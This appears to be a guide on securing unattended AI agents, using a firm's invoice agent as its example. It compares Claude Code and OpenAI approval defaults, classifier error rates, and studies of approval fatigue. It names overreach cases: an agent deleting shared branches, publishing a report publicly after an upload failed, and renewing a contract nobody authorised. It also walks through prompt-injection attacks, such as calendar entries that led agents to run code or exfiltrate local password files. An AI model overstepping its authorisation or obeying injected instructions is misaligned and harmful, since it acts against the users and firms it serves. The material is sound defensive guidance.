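A run that waits is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the work stays undone until someone opens the run. It can be worse if the agent finishes without the tool, because the result may look complete. For example, if the tool for reading contracts is set to "Always ask", the agent might list invoice amounts without any contract terms to compare them against. The prompt should therefore tell the agent to name every source it couldn't open, and the bookkeeper should test this by running the task once with a tool withheld.

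Claude Code also has local tasks, which run on the user's computer. If a local task needs approval during a run, it stalls until the user finds the session and answers. Anthropic says a run can be skipped because the previous one is still in progress, so one unanswered approval request could make the firm miss several runs.

To avoid stalls, Anthropic recommends starting a new local task by hand, watching for permission prompts and selecting "always allow" for each one. Later runs skip most of those prompts. This is reasonable for reading files but risky for sending mail, because the bookkeeper approves it while looking at a harmless test invoice, and her approval still applies in three months' time, whatever the agent is reading then. She can review and revoke these approvals on the task's page. Some tools don't offer "always allow", so a task that needs one of them will stall on every run.

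OpenAI's workspace agents can stall in the same way, since their write actions need approval by default. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) sets up an agent that researches the next day's sales meetings, saves a brief on each and emails a summary every weekday at 4 p.m. It tells readers to check the first run for approvals or failed actions before they rely on the email. If an approval prompt holds up the email, the builder can remove the prompt for that one action, where the app offers a custom setting, and limit who can receive the mail. This would be better than switching the whole app to "Never ask".

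A program that starts an OpenAI agent can check the run's status through a beta feature. A status of "suspended" means the agent is waiting for an outside action or a tool, and the program has to allow for that wait. According to OpenAI, the program can't retrieve the agent's answer. It receives only a link to the conversation, which a person has to open.

### Claude Code includes every connector by default

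A new cloud task in Claude Code starts with all the connectors on the user's account, and the user has to remove those the task doesn't need. Anthropic documented this default in April 2026 and again in the June edition of *Automate work with routines*, and it is still in the current documentation.

This is the opposite of fail-safe defaults. Suppose a programmer at the firm connected her mailbox in March to find one old message. In October she creates a nightly task that reviews code. Unless she opens the connectors tab and removes the mailbox, the task can read her mail and perhaps send messages under her name. Nothing stops working if she forgets, so she has no reason to notice.

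Anthropic has also reduced the danger by adding an automatic check. According to the June edition, runs had no approval prompts, and Claude could use every tool of an included connector, even those that write data, without asking. Runs now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for a person. This check is better than none, but removing the mailbox from the list is safer, because the run then has no mail for an attacker to steal.

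Anthropic also limits what the saved prompt can authorise. Claude treats the prompt as its assignment, but not as approval for particular actions during the run. So writing "I approve all payments" into the prompt shouldn't count as consent to a payment six weeks later.

OpenAI's agents receive only the apps that someone adds while building them, though the software that helps with the building may propose some. The main differences are these:

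| How the run starts | Whose accounts it uses | Which connectors it gets | Write actions with nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task | The creator's | All of the creator's, unless removed | A second model allows or blocks most of them |
| OpenAI schedule | The schedule creator's, plus any the agent owns | Those added to the agent | Wait for approval by default |
| OpenAI agent in Slack | Shared ones only | Those added to the agent | Wait for approval by default |
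| Call to an OpenAI agent | Generally shared ones | Those added to the agent | Wait for approval by default |

OpenAI's defaults are safer for a firm setting up its first unattended agent. They are also more annoying, and a builder can switch off the approvals for convenience. A carefully trimmed Claude Code task could easily be safer than an OpenAI agent whose builder chose "Never ask" throughout.

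### How the risk grows with the number of runs

The formula for repeated attack attempts also works for repeated runs. Assume that each run has an independent 0.1% chance of acting on hostile content. This is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate. Over *n* runs, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

| Schedule | Runs in a year | Chance of at least one event | Average number of events |
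|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | About 5% | 0.05 |
| Every weekday | 260 | About 23% | 0.26 |
| Hourly | 8,760 | Over 99.9% | About 9 |

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing on each run, independent of the others, it is almost certain to fail at least once in a year of hourly runs. A firm that tests the agent 20 times without trouble has learned little about this risk, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 20 tests 98% of the time.

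However, real runs aren't independent, so the table can overstate the effect of running the agent more often. Suppose outsiders send the firm two hostile emails a year. If the agent reads each message only once, an hourly agent reads the same two emails as a weekly one and has no more chances to go wrong. If every run rereads the whole inbox, an hourly agent may read the same hostile email 168 times in a week. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again, so these repeats add less risk than 168 different hostile emails would. Limiting each run to new invoices may therefore help as much as running the agent less often.

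The more often an agent runs, the more bad runs it can complete before anyone notices a problem. If a bookkeeper reads the results once a week, a weekly agent can complete one bad run before she sees it, while an hourly agent can complete 168.

When strangers can set off a trigger, an attacker can choose the number of attempts, *n*. If each attempt again has a 0.1% chance of success, 693 attempts give an even chance that at least one succeeds, and a script can easily open 693 pull requests. Hourly caps slow the attack and make it easier to notice, but they don't stop a patient attacker.

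Claude Code's cloud tasks can repeat at most once an hour. The form for creating local tasks has the same limit, but a user can get around it by asking Claude in a session to run a task every 30 minutes.

Local tasks can also run late. If the computer is asleep at one or more scheduled times, the app runs only the most recent missed task when the computer wakes, provided it was due within the last seven days. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m., and suggests telling the agent in the prompt what to do if it runs late.

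### Limits for unattended work

An unattended task should have fewer connectors than the same task with someone watching. A person who starts an agent by hand can leave a calendar or chat connector on in case it is useful, because she will see what the agent does with it. When the agent runs on a schedule, nobody is there to notice a problem, and each spare connector is one more source of hostile text or one more way for data to leak.

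The task should also do nothing that is hard to undo. The invoice agent can draft a reply to a supplier, since the bookkeeper can delete the draft if it is wrong, but it should not send the reply, because she cannot take it back. Payments, deletions and changes to contracts are also hard to undo.

Few people need to create or edit triggers. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn off Claude Code's cloud tasks for every member, which also stops existing tasks. Enterprise organisations with custom roles can give the permission to only some members. At OpenAI, an administrator must let users create access tokens before anyone can set up a call from another program.

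Control over who can edit a scheduled agent's instructions matters as much as control over who can create the schedule. An OpenAI schedule runs the agent's published version as the person who created the schedule, and anyone with the "Can edit" permission can publish a new version. If a bookkeeper created the schedule, a colleague could rewrite the instructions on Friday, and the agent would follow them on Monday using the bookkeeper's accounts. In Claude Code's local tasks, the prompt is an ordinary file on the computer, and changes to it take effect on the next run. Any program that can write to that file can change what the agent does without changing the schedule.

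An agent may also be able to create a schedule. If an injection got it to create one, the attack would continue after the run ended, as Radware's did by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. *2.2 Modes and Governance* lists creating scheduled tasks among the actions that Claude's Auto mode doesn't approve by itself. A user who is asked to approve a schedule they didn't request should refuse and find out what the agent had just read.

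Every recurring task needs an end date, because the reason for it will probably disappear before anyone remembers to delete it. A one-off task in Claude Code turns itself off after it runs, but the settings Anthropic lists for a recurring Cowork task don't include an end date, so the firm has to put the date in somebody's calendar. Writing it into the prompt is a poor substitute, because runs will still start after that date with all their access.

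Finally, one named person should read the results. If the whole finance team receives the report, each member can assume that someone else has read it. For the first month or so, the named reader should also open the transcript of every run, and after that at least the transcript of any run whose report looks unusually short. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. According to Anthropic, blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript.

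### Settings for the Monday run

The firm keeps one trigger, the weekly schedule. Incoming mail, messages in the finance channel and other programs can't start the agent. The bookkeeper creates the task in a Claude account that has only the mail and drive connectors, and she picks the invoice folder so that the task doesn't run without it.

The administrator allows the few connector tools that the run needs in advance and blocks the others, so no connector request should be left waiting for approval at 7 in the morning. Sending mail is more difficult because Claude's own settings can't limit the recipients. The firm allows the send tool only if its mail administrator has restricted the account to sending to addresses inside the firm. Otherwise the firm blocks the tool, and the bookkeeper reads the agent's note in the finished session.

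The prompt instructs the agent to compare the invoices that have arrived since the last run, save the comparison in the folder, draft a reply for each disagreement, and list anything it couldn't open. It doesn't include instructions to settle disputes or approve invoices.

The bookkeeper reads the result when she arrives on Monday. She checks the disputed amounts against the contracts, sends the replies she agrees with from her own account, and approves the payments herself. If there is no result by 9, she checks whether the computer was awake and starts the task by hand. The firm has put a date six months ahead in her calendar, and on that day she pauses the task unless she can say why the firm still needs it.

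## Who approves an action before it runs

When the bookkeeper put the invoice task on a schedule, she had to choose an approval mode, which determines whether a person, an automatic check or nothing reviews an action before it runs. Claude Cowork calls these three modes Manual, Auto and Skip. Other vendors offer much the same choice. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, for example, lists these options for the company's own agent: default approvals, an automatic mode in preview and a bypass.

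Anthropic now starts most of its users in Auto. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as an option for programmers. On 14 August it became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps. On Enterprise plans, new Cowork tasks still start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an administrator can remove Auto from the menu or keep Manual as the default. Changing the default doesn't affect scheduled tasks, so someone has to check the mode on each of those.

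Sources differ on which mode Claude Code starts in on Enterprise plans. Anthropic's documentation lists Manual, while *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version of 12 November, lists Auto for every plan. Administrators who need a particular mode should set it explicitly.

### What each reviewer has to go on

A person in Manual mode sees the request and can draw on what they know. The bookkeeper may remember that a supplier changed banks last month, or she can phone and ask. But the request may not show her what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let every action through without a prompt. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request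 to run a short script looks routine even if nobody has read the code in it.

In Auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes the decision. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of events in Claude Code:

1. Any rule that the user or the organisation has written for the action applies first. A "deny" rule refuses it, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing files in the working folder go ahead without a check, apart from some protected locations.
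3. The classifier reviews most of what remains, such as commands and requests to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the actions Claude has proposed. It doesn't receive web pages, file contents or anything else that tools return, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations either, because Anthropic doesn't want them to sway it toward a bad decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant context. If Claude proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether Claude looked the job up or invented it.

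Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March, describes how the classifier checks an action. The classifier works out what the action would do, however the command is worded, and compares that effect with a list of harms, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a review that protects other people. It then judges whether the user authorised this particular action, which requires more than the action being related to the user's goal. Since then, Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside. To take one of those actions, the user has to leave Auto mode or run the command personally.

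If a user tells Claude not to contact suppliers, the classifier treats that as a reason to block messages to them. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Claude Code can remove the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Shortening the conversation doesn't remove a "deny" rule.

In Skip mode, most actions run without review. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's version of this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't damage anything outside, and an agent with access to the firm's mailbox isn't isolated in that way.

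### Actions that still ask a person

For connectors, the approval mode combines with the setting on each tool. Anthropic's current table confirms the course notes on tools that need approval and covers two more settings:

| Setting on the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automatic check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
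| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Readers of the first row can easily miss that choosing "Always allow" to stop prompts in Manual mode also removes the classifier's check in Auto mode, so a tool that sends mail shouldn't be set to "Always allow".

"Always ask" is the most useful of the four options for an action that needs a person's approval, but Anthropic is still introducing it, and an organisation's settings can hide it. It covers only one tool, so Claude may get the same information through another without asking. The person's answer also replaces the automatic check, so no other check would catch a careless "Allow once".

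In the browser, Anthropic requires the user's permission in every mode before Claude changes permission settings, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information. Claude may not create accounts or handle credit card data there. In October, Anthropic promised on its safety page that Cowork's deletion prompt would appear "in any mode", but it now adds that this protection doesn't cover computer use. This gives the invoice firm another reason to leave computer use off.

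Claude Code's "ask" rules also apply in every mode, and if a run can't show a prompt, Claude Code refuses the action. A command to delete the user's whole home folder brings up a prompt even in the mode that skips other checks, but in Auto mode the classifier decides whether the command runs.

### Overreach without an attacker

Prompt injection is only one reason to review actions. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overreach. Overreach is hard to spot because the agent understands the user's goal and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

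Anthropic's engineers give several examples from an internal log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project, and Claude tried to delete the copies on the shared server as well. Another user said "cancel my job", and Claude picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In a later case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

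An agent can also mistake an ordinary remark for consent. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher casually told an agent to "continue", meaning "go on talking", and the agent took this as consent and started installing software.

The invoice agent could overreach in the same way. If the bookkeeper writes "sort out the disputed invoices", she probably wants a list and some drafts, but the agent might reasonably conclude that it should resolve a dispute by accepting the supplier's revised price.

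### The study of 1,053 testers

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The March report gave 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. People's settings are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

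To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

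The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
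| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone stopped in this study.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even early in a session they missed more than four in five, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Many may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

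The study's main limit is that the testers weren't working on their own codebase, and a programmer guarding her own project might well look harder. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate for this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product to justify a new default. These are reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too wide to dismiss.

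Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose Manual may have done so because their work was riskier.

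### The classifier's error rates

The March report describes tests of the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then runs a slower review of whatever the filter flags.

| Test | Number of actions | Error rate, quick filter alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests from Anthropic's staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
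| Real overreaching actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review removes nearly all of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because people would soon go back to skipping checks altogether if a tool blocked one harmless action in 12.

An agent makes so many harmless requests that blocking even 0.4% of them produces many false alarms. If it makes 10,000 harmless requests and 10 overreaching ones, then at these rates the classifier blocks about 40 of the harmless requests and eight of the overreaching ones, so five in six blocks are false alarms. Claude can usually find another way after a false alarm. A person in Manual mode could face up to 10,010 prompts while looking for the same 10 overreaching requests.

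The classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands in August and missed 17% of overreaching actions in March, but these figures come from different tests. The August test inserted plainly dangerous commands into people's sessions. The March test used 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude went too far in carrying out the user's request, so the danger depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

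The sample of 52 is also small. With about nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%, so the two results don't show that the classifier improved between March and August. The 17% is more relevant to the invoice agent, because that agent is more likely to exceed vague instructions than to run a plainly destructive command.

Two outside firms also tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in Auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. An automatic reviewer made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6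 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with review.

### From code to mail, files and websites

When Anthropic announced Auto mode for its other apps, it noted that the published data were only for Claude Code. It is uncertain whether those data apply to office work, which differs from coding in ways that could make the results better or worse.

Some make the classifier's job harder. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but the bookkeeper can't take back an email. Mistakes can also be harder to spot, because an email that quotes the wrong price looks like any other email, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. The classifier would need the contract to catch the wrong price, but in Claude Code it doesn't receive what tools return. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that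 the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

People may do better with office work than the testers did with code. The best independent evidence is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving mail, travel, purchases and files. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task.

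People who were asked to review every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of those. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't visibly improve people's judgement, though 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are hardly enough to cause fatigue.

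A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added some late recruits to this group alone, which weakens the comparison. All three groups felt about equally in control, so how users feel about an approval system is a poor guide to whether it works.

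The 59.6% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because Yan's participants read plain descriptions that named the recipient, the data or the amount, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. The study was also a simulation by a single researcher, but it suggests that people's performance depends a lot on what they are judging and how the prompt describes it. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport, which nobody had asked for, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged the actions more by their likely harm than by whether the task called for them.

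Neither result shows how well a classifier judges an email to a supplier. Yan mentions an outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests, and office requests are often ambiguous. Until someone publishes a test on mail and documents, a firm should treat Auto mode as much better than Skip, but not as proven to match a bookkeeper who reads a short, clear approval request.

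### The case for asking a person

Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that Auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful review when the stakes are high. Its safety page recommends Manual for work with sensitive files or accounts, and for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as sending messages. But switching a whole task to Manual also brings prompts for trivial steps, which teaches people to click without reading. Requiring approval for only one or two kinds of action avoids this.

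Users push back when the question is worth their time. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Claude presents a plan once, before it starts the work, in ordinary language. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't mean they would catch a dangerous step in one, because many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. A user may just prefer a different approach.

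*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants based their permission decisions on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The paper recommends that tools show whether an action can be reversed and let users reject an approach as well as a single action. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. That counts against the "always allow" button, which creates a permanent rule even when the user clicks it because they are tired of repeated requests.

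*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research platform whose agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They also ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder, because a change there could alter the agents' own permissions.

The wording of approval prompts matters as much as their number. The bookkeeper learns almost nothing from "Allow send_message?" A useful request would include the recipient's address, the text, the attachments, and a note that the address is outside the firm and that nobody can recall the message once it is sent. She can judge all of that without knowing anything about software.

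### Approvals for the invoice agent

The invoice agent should ask a person before it writes to a supplier or permanently deletes a file. Both actions are hard to undo, and rare enough for someone to read each request properly. The agent doesn't need approval to read invoices, compare prices, save the comparison or send its note to the bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper already checks and sends messages to suppliers herself, so each draft serves as the approval request. If she is away, nothing goes out, which is safer than relying on a prompt during the Monday run.

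The scheduled run does not include deletion. If the bookkeeper later asks the agent to clear the folder while she is at her desk, she should compare the agent's list of file names with Cowork's prompt before selecting "Allow".

The scheduled task runs in Auto. The tools that only read mail and contracts can be set to "Always allow", but the send tool stays at "Needs approval" so that the automatic check reviews the agent's internal note before it is sent.

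## What the grants allow together

An approval prompt covers one action, and most settings cover one layer, so neither addresses what two permissions that are harmless alone can do together. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends reviewing each capability "alone and in combination". For example, an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the firm can disclose that data, and an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can get around controls set elsewhere.

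Two checks, both starting from a list of every grant the agent has, cover most of what the grants allow together. A second-route check looks for another way to reach something that a setting was meant to protect. A path check looks for a way from untrusted content, through private data, to an outward action.

### The second-route check

The limits on a single connector narrow each other, because an action has to pass all of them. Layers don't narrow each other. The agent can take an action if any layer allows it:

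effective access = what connectors allow ∪ what folders and local programs allow ∪ what the browser allows

An agent's effective access is the union (∪) of everything its layers of settings allow, so it is at least as wide as the most permissive layer.

The invoice agent's drive connector is read-only, but if a colleague signs in to the same drive in the agent's browser and forgets to sign out, the agent can edit contracts there with the colleague's rights. Many cloud drives also come with a program that keeps a copy of the files in an ordinary folder and uploads every change. If the office computer has this program and somebody gives the agent access to that folder, the agent can edit a contract there, and the program will upload the new version under the account of whoever installed it. In both cases, the connector's settings page still correctly shows read-only access.

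It is easier to find such routes by starting from what the firm wants to protect than by going through the settings pages:

| Resource | Intended route | Other possible routes | What closes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts on the drive | Connector, view only | The drive's website in a browser; a synced copy on the computer | The list of approved sites; connecting only the invoice folder |
| The agent's mailbox | Connector, sending only inside the firm | Webmail in a browser; the mail program on the computer | The list of approved sites; computer use switched off |
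| Other files on the office computer | None | Local extensions; a browser that can open local files | Blocking extensions; the list of approved sites |
| The web | Built-in browser, one portal | Code in the sandbox; web search and web fetch; the Chrome extension | A separate switch for each |

An agent can reach the web by more routes than it can reach anything else. Anthropic states that the sandbox's network limits don't apply to web fetch, web search or MCP connectors, including Claude in Chrome. An administrator who switches off network access therefore stops only the agent's code from reaching the internet. Web fetch opens only search results and addresses the user has shared, so an attacker can't easily direct it to a page of their choice. But search results bring strangers' pages into the agent's context, and search queries send text outside the firm.

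Pluto Security, a company that examined Cowork's internals, also found that web search bypassed the network controls, and recommends turning it off unless a job needs it. Its description of where Cowork runs is out of date, but Anthropic's current page also describes the bypass. The invoice firm doesn't need web search, but the earlier settings didn't turn it off. An owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can do so for the whole organisation.

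Pluto points out that an employee can also avoid a firm's restrictions by signing in to a personal Claude account on a work computer. On Enterprise plans, the firm can have its network equipment mark all traffic to Claude so that Claude accepts only the firm's own accounts. Pluto says Team plans lacked this feature, so a small firm may have to rely on a clear rule and on managing the computer.

Once the table is complete, the firm can test it by asking the agent to add a line to a dummy contract "by any means available". Agents look for workarounds when a step fails, even when no attacker is involved. If the dummy contract changes, the table is missing a route.

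### From a calendar to the computer

In early 2026, researchers published two attacks that started with a calendar entry and reached the victim's computer. In both, the dangerous access came from a layer the victim may not have associated with calendars.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who had connected Google Calendar to Claude and installed a desktop extension that could run commands. A calendar event contained plainly visible instructions to download and run some code. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude took this as permission to follow the event's instructions and ran the code through the extension, which runs outside any sandbox.

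LayerX, which sells browser security, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Because of that requirement, LayerX's count of more than 10,000 affected users is a poor guide to how many people were exposed. But such accidents can still happen when a person allows an extension to run commands because only she will be giving it work, then connects a calendar months later without remembering that outsiders can put events in it.

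Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* demonstrates an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. The victim receives an ordinary-looking meeting invitation and asks Comet to accept it. Text further down the invitation sends the agent to the attacker's website, which presents opening local files as part of accepting the meeting. The agent finds and reads a file of passwords, then sends the contents to the attacker's server by opening a page whose address contains them. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

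The victim had never connected a folder. But an ordinary browser can display files from the computer it runs on if the user types in their address, and Comet's agent could do the same. Granting the agent access to the browser therefore also gave it access to local files, which no settings page showed.

Perplexity's repair also shows how easy it is to miss a second route. Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and on 23 January Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent from opening local file addresses. Four days later, Zenity found that a variant of the same address still worked. On 13 February, it confirmed that a second patch had closed this route. The final block is in the browser's code, so the agent can't bypass it, whatever instructions an invitation contains. The user can still open local files herself.

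In another attack on Comet, Zenity took over a victim's account at 1Password, a password manager. The Decoder reports that the agent could use the unlocked vault and that some of the two companies' fixes protect only people who switch them on. An unlocked password manager is a second way into every account whose password it holds, so it doesn't belong in a browser profile that an agent uses unless each login needs the user's approval.

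### The lethal trifecta

A second-route check would have shown that Comet could read local files, but not why a calendar invitation made this dangerous. Seeing why requires tracing the data from the text an attacker can write to the place where the attacker can collect the result.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the best-known version of this check on 16 June 2025. He warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

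- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out.

The theft fails if any one of these three conditions is missing. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads no untrusted content, the attacker can't instruct it. If it can't communicate externally, it can't send the data out.

One tool can supply all three. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub that could read issues on public projects (bug reports and comments that anyone can post), read the user's private code, and publish that code in a proposed change to a public project.

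Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. According to Willison, that only helps with products whose tools the vendor chose. When a user combines a calendar from one company with a file tool from another, no vendor has reviewed the combination, so the user has to review it.

Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to detect injections, and calls a 95% catch rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, later gave him some support. In it, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers from a competition with 500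 participants defeated all 12.

Attack success rates in Anthropic's recent browser tests are also near zero. These results come from newer models and a harder test, so they deserve more trust than results from a fixed list of old attacks, but the earlier defences looked just as good until someone tested them with stronger attacks. Giving the agent no way to send data out protects the firm whether or not the model notices the attack.

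### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a related rule on 31 October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a setting. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find "another reliable means of validation".

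Meta works through an example of each pair:

| The agent has | The developer restricts | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Acting and sending | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details, but needs her confirmation for every booking or payment |
| A and C | Sensitive systems and private data | A research assistant that fills in forms on any website, in an isolated browser with no signed-in sessions |
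| B and C | Untrustworthy inputs | A coding agent that changes internal systems, but reads only material from approved authors |

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session if it does so in a safe order. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must last for the rest of the session because any hostile page the agent read while searching is still in its context. If communication were restored, the agent could follow the page's instructions while it has access to internal data.

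The restriction can limit a property rather than remove it. Meta accepts an email agent that reads strangers' messages and the user's inbox if it can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks the draft. The invoice firm has used both measures.

### Harm without data theft

Willison liked the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only stolen data, while "change state" also covers deleted files, unwanted purchases and the code that Claude ran in LayerX's test. He then updated his post *New prompt injection papers* to object that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe", even though it can do harm without any private data. He wrote that making an exception for this combination spoils the simplicity of the rule.

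How serious this is depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Suppose an agent reads supplier emails and can place orders on a portal, but has no access to private files. A hidden instruction in an email could make it order 500 boxes of paper. If the ordering account counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and breaks the Rule of Two. If "sensitive" means only confidential, the agent passes. The firm should use the wider meaning and count every account in which a wrong action would cost money, although few useful agents would then have only the pair of properties that Willison criticises.

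Meta also doesn't say whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory or standing instructions. The term should cover both, because an injection saved in those instructions during one session can take effect in a later session with different tools.

Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't protect against agent mistakes, excessive privileges or a false answer caused by an injection. In an example from OpenAI's guide that involves no attacker, an invoice agent discovers that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment is within the limit and the vendor is approved, but nobody authorised the agent to sign the firm up to a new contract. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would flag this, because none of the text the agent read was malicious.

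### False alarms and lost usefulness

Both rules also flag combinations that do little harm. For example, an agent might copy a supplier's invoice number into that supplier's message form. It would then have read untrusted content, handled business data and sent it outside, but the supplier already had the number. Meta's coding agent filters what it reads by author, and because Meta expects false alarms, it lets people release harmless material that the filter has blocked.

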